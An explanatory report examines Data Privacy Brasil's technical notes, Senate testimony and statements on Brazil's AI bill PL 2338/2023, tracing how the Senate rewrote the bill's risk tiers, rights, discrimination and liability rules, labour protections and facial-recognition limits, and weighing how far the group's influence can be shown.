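# Data Privacy Brasil's technical notes on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

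## The organisation, its notes and the bill

Data Privacy Brasil is a civil society organisation from São Paulo that works on data protection and other digital rights. In 2023 and 2024 it campaigned over PL 2338/2023, a bill for a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence. The bill would ban some uses of AI that it classes as excessive risk and impose extra duties on others that it classes as high risk. It would also give rights to people affected by AI systems and set up public supervision. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill on 3 May 2023, and the Senate passed a heavily rewritten version on 10 December 2024. It is not yet law. Over those nineteen months the group published notes and analyses, spoke in the Senate and joined a wider campaign. It consistently argued for a law based on rights and graded risk, while much of Brazilian business had initially wanted a short statement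 of principles.

### Who the group is and who paid

Data Privacy Brasil comprises a school, which teaches courses on privacy and data protection, and a non-profit research association, which publishes studies and technical notes. Its directors in 2023 were Bruno Bioni, Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli. Bioni, the founder, holds a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo and wrote a book on the role and limits of consent in data protection. The directors themselves wrote much of the organisation's work on the AI bill.

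The group's longest text on the bill is a position paper by Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), *Key Themes in AI Regulation*. It came out of a project called *Where the sabIA sings*, a pun on the sabiá, a Brazilian thrush, and IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. Three bodies funded the project: Luminate, a foundation set up by Pam Omidyar and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; Eko, which campaigns against abuses by large corporations; and the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party. The acknowledgement gives no sums and covers only this project, not the organisation's whole budget.

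### How the bill travelled

A Brazilian bill can start in either house of Congress. A committee examines it, and one member, the rapporteur, writes a report, often with a substitute text, which is a full rewrite that replaces the original. The committee votes on the report, then the full house (the plenary) votes. The bill then goes to the other house. If the second house passes it unchanged, it goes to the president of the Republic, who can sign or veto it. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first, which accepts or rejects the amendments before the bill goes to the president.

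In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies approved an earlier AI bill, 21/2020, which set out general principles and relied mostly on self-regulation by sector. Academics and civil society groups objected to its thin content and to the speed of the vote. In February 2022 Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for that bill and two Senate bills. Bioni and colleagues recount that the Commission worked for 240 days, heard more than 90 people, opened a public consultation, and in December 2022 delivered a report of over 900 pages with a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco introduced that draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

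In August 2023 the Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA) to examine the AI bills. The committee had 120 days but took about sixteen months.

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, put a substitute text before the committee (CTIA) on 24 April 2024. In June he presented a preliminary report that dealt with hundreds of proposed amendments, and on 4 July he presented a further version and recommended approval. According to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, a network of existing agencies replaced the planned single central AI regulator during this period. The next text, of 28 November, was more favourable to business. Zanatta and Rielli write that Gomes eased the duties on high-risk uses and, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, removed protections for workers. He published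 another supplement on 3 December. The CTIA approved his report unanimously on 5 December, and the plenary passed the bill on 10 December. Matching a request to a result therefore requires knowing which of Gomes's five texts the request addressed, and the last two appeared only five days apart.

The Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on the bill in late November 2026, almost two years after the Senate did. At the start of June, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, hoped for a vote in the special committee by 9 June and in the plenary by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed it because the Chamber's text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An amended bill goes back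 to the senators. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was considering the bill together with 37 others, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, argued on 11 November that traditional legislation cannot keep up with the technology, so governance models need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates, according to Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*. President Lula's government had made the bill a priority for the end of the year, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November. Four days later, Leitão (2026),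 in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, still described the bill as stalled and blamed deputies aligned with the technology platforms. The other reports confirm the delay, but the explanation is a columnist's interpretation of the deputies' motives.

### What the group wrote and said

Two of the five most important interventions were short public statements. In *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Zanatta and Bioni (2023) welcomed the bill when Pacheco introduced it. Data Privacy Brasil published the unsigned *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) two days before the committee vote.

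| Date | Author | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Zanatta and Bioni | Public statement | Welcome the bill and ask Congress to put fundamental rights first |
| 2023, after the CTIA's creation in August | Bioni and colleagues | Technical note (position paper) | Compare the bill with other Brazilian and foreign proposals |
| 11 June 2024 | Rafael Zanatta | Testimony | Put the group's case to the Senate |
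| 3 December 2024 | Data Privacy Brasil | Public statement | Back Gomes's text of 28 November and oppose further cuts |
| Between 5 and 10 December 2024 | Zanatta and Rielli | Technical analysis, with a call to vote for the bill | Explain what the committee's text kept and what it lost |

These documents differ in kind and in what they can show about influence. The May 2023 statement is a few paragraphs long. In it, Zanatta and Bioni praised the risk categories, the rules on civil liability and the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, and hoped for a proper public debate. They did not ask for any article to be reworded, so the statement contains nothing that a later draft could have adopted.

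The position paper is the only full technical note of the five, though the group had written an earlier one in 2021, on Bill 21/2020. The position paper covers risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessments and generative AI. An algorithmic impact assessment is an analysis of how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights and how to limit the harm. Bioni and colleagues chose the first two themes because they saw them as a way to combine risk-based and rights-based regulation. They added generative AI because it had raised the most questions since the release of ChatGPT, as a system with many possible uses is hard to fit into a scheme that grades risk by context. Another chapter covers issues particular to Brazil.

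Bioni and colleagues use charts to compare PL 2338/2023 with four other Brazilian AI bills, Brazil's data protection law and a draft on data in criminal investigations, and then with foreign texts such as the European Union's AI Act (still a proposal at the time), Canada's AI bill and a Chilean bill. They wanted to know how far Brazil was converging with the rest of the world, which they call interoperability, and where it ought to differ. They worried that Brazilian legislators would copy European law without asking whether it suited a far more unequal country. Most of the foreign texts come from richer countries or international organisations, which is in some tension with that worry. They acknowledge this and explain that they chose the proposals the Brazilian press covered most. Some of the texts regulate AI in general and others only automated decisions, so the entries in a chart's row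 are not always directly comparable.

The passages useful for tracing influence are those where Bioni and colleagues asked for more than the bill already contained, because a later draft could have adopted or ignored those requests. For instance, they wanted a fuller chapter on public participation in judging AI risks, and they pointed out that the impact assessments did not expressly cover collective rights such as work and the environment.

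Zanatta's statement of 11 June 2024 counts as testimony because it went directly to senators. Gomes's preliminary report came out the same month. The group's later analysis mentions that the group took part in a Senate thematic session on the bill, where it presented findings from four years of research.

By December the group was mostly defending the bill against further changes. In its statement of 3 December, it supported Gomes's text of 28 November, although it thought that text had set back workers' rights. It said industry was still trying to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more of the development stage from impact assessment, and drop a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention. A few days later, Zanatta and Rielli criticised the 28 November text more bluntly, describing it as a move towards private interests. The two documents are compatible, because the group could dislike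 the text and still fear that further changes would make it worse. The group's support for a text is therefore weak evidence that the group had shaped it.

Zanatta and Rielli's analysis is the hardest of the five to classify. Most of it compares in detail the definitions, rights, risk tiers and regulators in the November version with those in the version the committee approved, but Zanatta and Rielli end by urging the Senate and then the Chamber to pass the bill without further losses. Its history of Gomes's rewrites begins in June 2024 and leaves out the text of 24 April.

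### Ways in

Bioni's seat on the Commission of Jurists gave the group more access than any of its notes did. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led the Commission. Zanatta and Rielli describe Bioni's work there as the group's participation in drafting. That is probably fair, but a commission drafts collectively, and neither their analysis nor the 2023 statement attributes any particular article to Bioni.

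Bioni's seat on the Commission also complicates the reading of the group's later work. When he and his colleagues concluded that PL 2338/2023 was the Brazilian bill closest to the international trend, he was the lead author and was judging a text he had helped to write. The group's May 2023 statement disclosed the connection by quoting him both as a director and as a member of the Commission. Readers can also check the paper's comparisons against the laws themselves.

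Zanatta and Rielli recall that the group also argued at public Senate hearings that a federal law would not work without specific rules for excessive and high risk. By their account, much of the private sector was arguing for the opposite in 2021 and 2022.

The group also acted through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations to which it belongs. In 2021 the coalition campaigned against a hurried vote on Bill 21/2020. On 29 November 2024, the day after Gomes's new text, the coalition published its own list of threats to PL 2338/2023, and the group's statement of 3 December linked to that list. Where the two asked for the same thing in the same week, it is nearly impossible to separate the group's influence from the coalition's.

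Gomes acknowledged the coalition when he presented his report on 5 December. He stressed the support the report had from several organisations, and Zanatta and Rielli name four: the banking federation Febraban, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, and the coalition. Data Privacy Brasil does not appear on their list under its own name, although they are directors of the group and had every reason to mention a more direct credit. Gomes was also thanking supporters of a finished text, which does not show who had suggested what.

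### What would count as influence

The group asked for a great many things and the Senate's text contains a great many things, so some overlap was bound to happen. Four questions help to tell overlap from influence:

- Did the group make the request before the text changed?
- Did the text move towards the request?
- Does the public record credit the group?
- Who else was asking for the same thing?

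The position paper predates all of Gomes's texts, so any of them could have drawn on it. The statement of 3 December has the same date as Gomes's last supplement, so it cannot safely be counted as an influence on that text. At most, it could have affected the votes of 5 and 10 December. Zanatta and Rielli published after the committee had voted, so they could have influenced only the plenary. Whatever was already in the bill of May 2023 did not come from the notes, though some of it may have come from Bioni.

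By the end, the group was mostly asking senators to leave provisions unchanged, so its influence is hard to judge from changes to the bill's text. A provision's survival doesn't by itself show that the group had any effect, but it may have had some where a documented attempt to remove the provision failed after the group had objected. For example, Senator Marcos Rogério proposed amendments to remove the copyright rules, and Gomes rejected them. But famous musicians and actors had also written to the senators about the bill, and their letter may well have carried more weight than a research group's statement.

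The strongest objection to crediting the group with a provision will often be that others were asking for it too. The group's comparative method strengthens that objection. Bioni and colleagues recommended graded risk partly because the European Union, Canada and others were already moving that way, and a senator's adviser could have taken the idea from the European proposal without reading the paper. Sometimes it was more surprising who else agreed. The 2023 paper argued that a general AI law should leave room for regulation by sector, and businesses in several industries wanted much the same in 2024 because they did not want a powerful new state agency.

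## Risk tiers, prohibited uses and impact assessments

Bioni and colleagues use "asymmetric regulation" to mean that a company's duties should grow with the risk its system poses in actual use. A language model that drafts restaurant menus and one that helps to sort benefit claims may run on the same code, but on this view only the second needs close supervision. The May 2023 bill applied this idea through three risk tiers. Article 14 banned excessive-risk uses. Companies with high-risk systems had to keep documentation, test reliability and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. All other systems fell into an unnamed residual tier with lighter duties, such as transparency and measures against discriminatory bias.

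Article 17 of the bill listed fourteen kinds of high-risk use, from hiring to border control, without defining high risk. Article 18 gave the future regulator nine criteria for updating the list, including the number of people affected, whether the harm is hard to reverse, whether a similar system has already caused damage, and how hard the system is to explain or audit. Bioni and colleagues valued this combination because the list gives companies legal certainty and the criteria keep the law from becoming outdated as technology changes.

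Grading risk doesn't settle who does the grading. The paper uses four models from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. In the first, officials multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. In the second, typical of US environmental law, an agency publishes a risk assessment before a project starts so that the public can debate it. In the third, which follows the British tradition, regulators score firms and activities and send inspectors where the scores are highest. In the fourth, companies manage their own risks with little state involvement.

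Bioni and colleagues found elements of all four models in the 2023 bill and wanted more public debate. Many AI risks are unknown, hard to quantify and socially contested, so they did not think experts and companies should settle them alone. Brazil already had a precedent in environmental law, where civil society representatives sit on councils that make rules and the public can speak at hearings on impact studies. The paper also grades each country's proposal against the four models, but the grades are rough. The row for Chile's bill repeats the chapter references from the Brazilian row, which looks like a copying error.

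### What the paper wanted changed

The 2023 bill fell well short of the environmental model. It referred to "different social segments affected" and "interested parties" without specifying who they were, and according to the paper's comparison, it provided for participation only when a company updated an assessment. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 gave representatives of affected people six weeks to respond, though it exempted small and medium-sized companies from consulting them. Bioni and colleagues wanted outsiders to see preliminary documents early enough to change the result, and companies to record participants' suggestions.

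They also called the bill timid about collective interests. An assessment limited to individual rights might cover whether a warehouse scheduling system treats one worker worse than another, but not whether it makes the job more dangerous for everyone. The text that the Senate committee (CTIA) approved on 5 December 2024 changed this only slightly. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the impact assessment still concerns "fundamental rights" and does not expressly mention work or the environment. A new definition of systemic risk does cover "individual and social fundamental rights", but only for general-purpose and generative systems.

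General-purpose AI systems were the paper's hardest case, because their developers often don't know the context in which people will use them. The 2023 bill asked suppliers to state a general-purpose system's intended uses in its preliminary assessment, the self-assessment that places a system in a risk tier. Suppliers had to meet the full high-risk duties only if one of those uses was on the high-risk list. The European Parliament instead put duties on the developers of such models regardless of how people would use them.

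Bioni and colleagues set out several fixes that would keep the risk-based scheme. The law could define general-purpose AI and set rules for it. It could require developers to manage both known and reasonably foreseeable risks, as the 2023 bill already did for high-risk systems. The bill recognised only suppliers and operators, so the law could also name more of the companies in the supply chain and divide the duties among them. The paper also describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and others to audit the developer's organisation, then the model, then each product built on it.

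The law professor Philipp Hacker had objected that the Parliament's approach in practice treated every large model as high risk, because it required each one to have a risk assessment covering health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. He thought few developers could comply. Bioni and colleagues conceded that costly parts of the assessment might need to change, but replied that the models already caused problems with disinformation, discrimination, copyright and competition, whatever their later uses, which justified some assessment. This is a reasonable argument for some assessment, but they don't say how much a developer can do before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

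By late 2024 the Senate's text included much of this. It defined general-purpose and generative systems and distinguished developers, distributors and "applicators", the organisations that put a system to use. It also required an identifier in synthetic content, so that people could check where an image or recording came from. The November version also required developers of generative AI to identify and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks" before commercial release, but the committee's December text dropped that duty. The clause's wording is close to the paper's, but it is just as close to the European Parliament's, so even its brief inclusion is poor evidence of the group's influence.

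### A CV-screening tool under the Senate's text

The committee's text would not apply to research, testing and development before an AI system's market release, provided the developer respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. For example, a software firm developing a tool to rank job applications would still have to follow data protection law if it trained the tool on real people's CVs.

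The 2023 bill had instead imposed governance duties on a system "from initial conception" until its withdrawal. The position paper supported this approach, citing the lawyer Maria Cecília Gomes, who told the Commission of Jurists in 2022 that developers should assess risks while they are building a system. Researchers have a fair case for the exemption, since most experiments never reach a customer. But it also means that nobody has to look for a discriminatory design while it is still easy to fix.

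The firm may carry out a preliminary assessment before selling the tool. The assessment was compulsory for every system under Article 13 of the 2023 bill, which also required the supplier to keep a record and let the regulator reclassify the system and punish a fraudulent assessment. Zanatta and Rielli write that companies "may conduct" the assessment and can use the result to show that they comply with the law. They discuss this under the heading of what the Senate kept and don't mention that the assessment used to be compulsory. Their detailed comparison covers only the November and December versions, so it doesn't show when the rule changed.

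A firm that does the assessment can easily classify a CV-ranking tool as high-risk. Ranking CVs is not on the list of prohibited uses, and the high-risk list includes systems for recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates, as it did in 2023. A firm that skips the assessment still seems to be bound by the high-risk duties, because those depend on what the tool is for. But a regulator may later find no record of how the firm understood its product, and that record would matter a great deal in less obvious cases.

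The bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The developer or applicator that introduces the system to the market or circulates it must carry out the assessment, in proportion to its role. When a supermarket uses a software firm's tool to rank job applicants, the firm knows how the ranking works and the supermarket knows which jobs it is filling, so each may ask the other for information, subject to trade secrets. They can choose their method, but they must at least examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce harm, and whether those measures work.

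In this example, the assessors might find that the tool marks down gaps in employment. The rule looks neutral but would push many mothers down the ranking, and the bill's definition of indirect discrimination covers neutral-looking criteria that put a group at an unlawful or abusive disadvantage. The firm could remove the criterion, test the rankings again and record the result. It must do this before the tool goes on the market, with the specific context in mind, and could combine the work with the separate impact report under the data protection law.

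The public would see the conclusions of impact assessments, except for trade secrets. Later regulation would determine how much is published and when a company must send its assessment to a regulator. Article 26 of the 2023 bill had set a minimum for publication: the tool's purpose and context, the measures against risk, the remaining risk, and any participation by affected groups. Zanatta and Rielli mention no such minimum in the December text. They report that companies may help the authority set the general criteria for assessments, and Gomes had by then removed the workers' role in them.

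The Senate's text also requires impact assessments to weigh benefits as well as risks, though a company assessing its own product will usually see the benefits more easily. Bioni and colleagues had cited a Council of Europe committee, which held that an impact assessment should only detect possible violations of rights, and that whether the benefits justify them should be decided afterwards. They also cited UNESCO's recommendation, which is closer to the Senate's text because it includes benefits from the start.

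### How the lists changed

The list of prohibited uses grew from four entries in 2023 to seven in the committee's text. The high-risk list shrank from fourteen to twelve, and several of the remaining entries became narrower.

| Use | Bill of May 2023 | Committee text of 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and managing workers | High risk | High risk |
| Education | High risk in general | High risk for decisive selection or grading, and for monitoring beyond safety |
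| Healthcare | High risk in general | High risk for aids to diagnosis and procedures that carry significant health risks |
| Biometric identification | High risk in general | High risk when aimed at recognising emotions |
| Credit scoring | High risk | Not listed |
| Predicting offences | High risk when administrative authorities profile individuals | Prohibited when based on personality or past behaviour; administrative profiling still high risk |
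| Making child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | Not listed | Prohibited |

The two entries on predicting offences appear to overlap, at least as Zanatta and Rielli summarise them. A tax authority that used a person's record to predict another violation could fall under both the ban and the high-risk list. The ban resembles one in the European Parliament's draft, which the position paper had compared with the Brazilian bill, noting that Brazil had no equivalent ban.

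### Facial recognition and autonomous weapons

Live facial recognition is the clearest case in which the group did not get what it asked for. The 2023 bill allowed the police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if Congress first passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in an individual criminal case. The case had to involve a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, a search for victims or missing people, or someone caught in the act. Bioni and colleagues called this a moratorium because nobody could use the technology until that law existed. They cited studies showing that these systems make more mistakes with marginalised groups.

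Gomes loosened the rule in the text he published in early June 2024. He told the Senate this on 11 June, explaining that he had tried to respect existing laws that authorise the technology for policing and criminal justice (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). At the same session, Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil asked senators to return to the moratorium by changing Article 13, item VII. He argued that the constitution commits Brazil to reducing the oppression of vulnerable groups, and that research had shown that the technology harms them.

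Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, of the National Council of Justice, gave him some support. He said that the rules his working group was drafting for the courts did not, at that stage, allow AI to identify fugitives by their faces, because the wrong person might be convicted. He expected the technology to improve and called the debate unfinished.

The committee's December text prohibits live identification but lists broad exceptions. Investigators may use it with a judge's prior authorisation if there is reasonable evidence that someone took part in a crime, they have no other means of proof and the offence is not minor. Police may also use it to find victims and missing people, to meet grave and imminent threats to life, and during flagrant crimes if they notify a judge immediately. The remaining exceptions cover escaped defendants, arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions. A camera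 has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one wanted person, so the exception for warrants could permit a great deal of routine scanning.

The 2023 rule was a moratorium because it required Congress to pass another law first. Zanatta and Rielli list no such condition in the Senate's text. Some safeguards survived, including review of each match by a public official. Zanatta and Rielli say the group opposed this part of the text throughout 2024, so the Senate moved away from a specific, public request made early enough to influence the bill.

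The treatment of autonomous weapons, by contrast, became stricter. The 2023 bill's list of prohibited uses did not mention them. By June 2024 Gomes was presenting a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons as one of the improvements in his new text, and said this was no time to leave loopholes. Zanatta praised the change in the Senado Federal debate and said that civil society organisations, including the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, had strongly criticised the earlier treatment of such weapons. The order of events is consistent with the coalition having influenced the change. However, Gomes did not say who had persuaded him, and a ban on weapons cost Brazilian companies much less than most of the coalition's other requests would have.

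### Credit scoring

The 2023 bill classed the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high risk. Gomes's June text left it out, and Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the Finance Ministry's secretary for economic reforms, told the Senate that the omission was right for now. He accepted that credit was one of the first fields where researchers noticed algorithmic discrimination, but argued that they had studied richer markets. Average consumer interest was about 10% a year in Europe, he said, and about 10% a month in Brazil. He thought Brazil's problem was closer to too much lending than too little, because more than half of the economically active population had a negative credit score and many of them still received loans, often on predatory terms.

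He also argued that heavy duties might keep new lenders out of the market. A few large banks dominate Brazilian lending and hold decades of customer data. New lenders lack that data, so algorithms are their only chance of competing. If problems appeared, he said, regulators could add credit scoring to the high-risk list later.

The figures do suggest that being refused a loan sometimes benefits the applicant. But they provide little evidence about whether an algorithm treats similar applicants alike, which is the reason for assessing it. Barbosa Pinto granted that algorithms tend to discriminate by sex and race and suggested that the bill could deal with this separately. Classifying credit scoring as high-risk would not have banned it. The competition argument is stronger, because an assessment costs a small lender more, relative to its size, than a large bank, though lighter duties for small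 firms could address much of this problem.

The government was divided. João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, said at the same session that the high-risk list might need adjusting in areas where the citizen is the weaker party, including access to credit. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, had opened the debate with the example of someone who struggles to get a loan because an AI system has discovered that relatives are behind on their debts. In December, the list still did not include credit scoring.

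In his speech, Zanatta praised the Finance Ministry's support for asymmetric regulation that would make life easier for new companies, but he did not mention credit scoring. Barbosa Pinto used the term "asymmetric regulation" differently from the 2023 paper, to mean rules that vary with a firm's size and stage of development. A small lender can still seriously harm the people it scores, so the two kinds of asymmetry will sometimes conflict.

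### Recommender systems and the power to add new uses

The Finance Ministry's argument depended on regulators being able to extend the high-risk list, and the committee's text kept that power. Article 15 lets authorities identify new high-risk uses according to the likelihood and severity of harm. Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, had praised the June version for combining a fixed list with updates that involved public participation and an analysis of the regulation's likely effects. Zanatta and Rielli report pressure to weaken Article 15's opening words, "possibly supported by the federal government". They give no evidence of the government's support, and they expected further attempts to weaken the wording after the vote.

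Until the last stage, the criteria regulators could consider when adding a use included risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Gomes removed these criteria in December, citing the need to guarantee freedom of expression, but the bill kept its definition of information integrity as an environment in which people can get reliable, diverse and accurate information.

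He also added Article 77, which leaves rules on online content that may affect freedom of expression to separate legislation, expressly including rules on the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, were not on the 2023 high-risk list, and they are not on the list that Zanatta and Rielli give for 5 December. In its statement two days earlier, Data Privacy Brasil defended a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention, which industry was trying to delete, but the group seems to have failed to keep it in the bill.

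Gomes had a principled case, because a regulator that can classify a recommendation system as dangerous to democracy has some power over political speech. In June he had insisted that the bill had nothing to do with regulating fake news, while Brant had argued at the same session that it could protect information integrity without censorship. The December wording settles the disagreement by taking the question away from the AI regulators. They could still add a new hiring or medical use to the list, but they could not restrict a recommendation system on these grounds until Congress passed another law.

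## Rights of affected people, workers and creators

Data Privacy Brasil wanted some rights to apply at every level of risk, with the risk tiers adding further duties, because a list of high-risk uses protects people only from the dangers its drafters foresaw. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Zanatta told the Senate in June 2024 that the state cannot know every risk AI will create, so companies should owe people transparency whatever their systems' risk tier.

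The 2023 bill followed this design. Pacheco (2023) explained in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that people would have basic rights whenever they dealt with an AI system, and stronger rights when the system had legal effects or significantly affected them. In a note for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) also welcomed the attempt to combine rules graded by risk with fundamental rights.

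### Which rights apply to whom

Article 5 of the 2023 bill gave six rights to people affected by AI. They could contest a decision or ask for human review only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, but the system's risk tier made no difference. The Senate's text keeps three rights for everyone and reserves the other three for people affected by high-risk systems.

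| Right | Bill of May 2023 | Senate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone, before using the system | Everyone |
| Privacy and data protection | Everyone | Everyone |
| Non-discrimination | Everyone, plus a ban on systems that could discriminate | Everyone, with a narrower definition |
| Explanation | Anyone affected, within 15 days (extendable once) | People affected by high-risk systems, within a reasonable time |
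| Contestation | Anyone whom a decision significantly affects | People affected by high-risk systems |
| Human review | Anyone whom a decision significantly affects, unless review is demonstrably impossible | People affected by high-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |

Until 28 November 2024, "relevant legal effects" remained one of the criteria for stronger rights and duties. Gomes wrote in *Complementação de Voto* that removing it would reinforce risk-based regulation and increase legal certainty. He had a point, because a company can check a list before it launches a product but can't always predict which decisions a court will consider significant.

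But the stronger rights now apply only to uses on the list. The Senate left credit scoring off it, so unless regulators add it, someone refused a loan by an algorithm couldn't use this bill to demand an explanation. They would have to rely on the data protection law, which lets people request a review of fully automated credit decisions. A job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking tool would have all three stronger rights, because hiring is on the list. Zanatta and Rielli count these rights among what the Senate kept, but don't mention that fewer people now have them.

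The right to information also shrank. The 2023 bill required companies to tell people in advance what a system did, who operated it, what part humans played in its decisions, which categories of personal data it used and how accurate it was. Article 5 of the Senate's text requires free and understandable information about a person's interaction with a system, including that it is automated. The article exempts systems used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence.

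The 2023 bill required explanations to cover the system's logic, its contribution to the decision, the data it processed and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion. The Senate's text requires a free explanation in simple language and leaves the deadlines to the regulator. Under this text, trade secrets may limit what a company has to explain. For example, an employer might tell an applicant that its hiring tool lowered their score because of a gap in employment but refuse to say by how much. The 2023 bill protected trade secrets in its rules for high-risk systems but didn't mention them in its article on the right to explanation.

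All three stronger rights also depend on the "state of the art", meaning what is technically possible at the time. In 2023 this phrase qualified only human participation in decisions. Gomes extended it so that the law would require what is feasible, and effective alternatives where something isn't. This is reasonable for a system that nobody knows how to explain. But companies sometimes choose a more accurate model they can't explain over a simple one they can, and the wording leaves it unclear whether they may then cite the limits of the model they chose.

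Human involvement before a decision became weaker too. Article 11 of the 2023 bill required a person to make the final decision when the result could be irreversible or endanger someone's life. In November 2024 Gomes removed a general "right to human determination", arguing that the rights to explanation, contestation and review already covered it for high-risk systems. Those rights mostly help people after a decision, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

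### Direct and indirect discrimination

A lender that never asks about race can still sort applicants by race if it uses data that correlates with race. The consumer protection institute Idec (2024) gave the example of the Brazilian credit bureau Serasa Experian, which used the first three digits of people's postcodes. Those digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived.

The 2023 bill defined discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, based on characteristics such as race, gender or age, whose purpose or effect is to deny people equal enjoyment of their rights. It defined indirect discrimination as occurring when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage a particular group, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate justification. In his explanatory statement, Pacheco traced both definitions to the Inter-American Convention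 against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022.

Zanatta and Bioni praised the bill for following the convention and for covering "proxy discrimination", in which something like a postcode stands in for race. Under these definitions, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which matters when the pattern comes from a model's training data rather than a person's choice. Using the convention also suited a group that didn't want Brazil simply to copy European law.

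The Senate kept both definitions but added that the discrimination must be "abusive or unlawful". Under the 2023 wording, a criterion that disadvantaged a group counted as discrimination unless there was a good justification, and in practice the company would have had to provide it. Under the Senate's wording, it seems the person affected must show that the criterion itself is abusive or unlawful. This would probably make it harder for a mother to prove discrimination when a hiring tool marks her down for a gap in employment.

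Gomes's text of April 2024 had also dropped Article 12, which banned systems that could lead to discrimination. Idec called this a significant step backwards and asked him to restore the article, because only a short entry in a list of rights remained. Zanatta told senators in June that keeping that entry was crucial, and recalled that the group had proposed anti-discrimination rules in a government consultation in 2019. That was early, but the Commission of Jurists could easily have taken such rules from the convention.

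### Who pays for damage

Fault-based liability requires a victim to show that someone acted carelessly, while strict liability requires only proof that the product or activity caused the damage. The Chamber's earlier AI bill, 21/2020, used fault-based liability, and Azevedo and colleagues objected that victims would have to prove what had gone wrong in systems that even the developers struggled to understand.

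In the 2023 bill, suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems were strictly liable, each according to its part in the damage. For other systems the bill presumed fault, so the company had to prove that it hadn't been careless. A company escaped liability if it had not circulated, used or profited from the system, or if the victim, a third party or an unavoidable outside event alone caused the damage. Zanatta and Bioni saw these rules as continuing the tradition of the 1990 Consumer Protection Code, which protects the weaker party.

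Gomes's text of April 2024 still distinguished between high-risk and other systems. On 8 May Idec asked him to make everyone in the supply chain strictly and jointly liable for damage from any AI system, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. It argued that presuming fault doesn't help enough, because neither the public nor the courts can easily see how these systems work or trace a defect through a long chain of suppliers. It also thought fault-based liability would give companies less reason to monitor their products, and considered it unconstitutional for public bodies, which the constitution already makes strictly liable. The recording industry association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other creative-sector bodies had also asked senators for strict liability, with the burden of proof always on developers.

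In June, Gomes's new text instead left liability to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code. He said this would reduce the burden on business and avoid unwanted side effects while the technology was still developing. Barbosa Pinto of the Finance Ministry supported him. He told the Senate that liability had been one of his main worries about the earlier versions because they could have made companies excessively liable. He argued that existing law gives judges enough room to deal with new situations, that consumers already have an effective regime of their own, and that Congress could write specific rules later, once the courts had learned from real cases.

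He also noticed a remaining problem. The Civil Code imposes strict liability for some risky activities, and judges might apply that rule to every system the AI bill classifies as high-risk. A doctor who used a diagnostic tool could then be strictly liable, which he thought undesirable.

The change matters little to consumers, because the consumer code already makes suppliers strictly liable, but it matters more to people such as job applicants. The 2023 bill would have made both the employer and the maker of a discriminatory hiring tool strictly liable. Without that rule, a judge may have to decide whether using the tool is a risky activity under the Civil Code. Idec thought existing law already supported strict liability, while Barbosa Pinto didn't want it to apply automatically. Leaving the question to the courts saves companies money, but the first victims bear much of the cost of the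 litigation needed to settle it.

Data Privacy Brasil had praised the bill's original rules on civil liability, but Zanatta didn't ask senators to restore them in his June speech. In December, he and Rielli wrote only that the civil liability rules "were also maintained", a comparison of the last two drafts that leaves out the earlier change.

### The loss on labour

On 28 November 2024, Gomes removed two protections for workers: rules to limit mass dismissals, and workers' right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli, who opposed the deletions, write that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had asked for them. They place CNI and FIESP on one side of the dispute, and the union confederation CUT and Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers, on the other.

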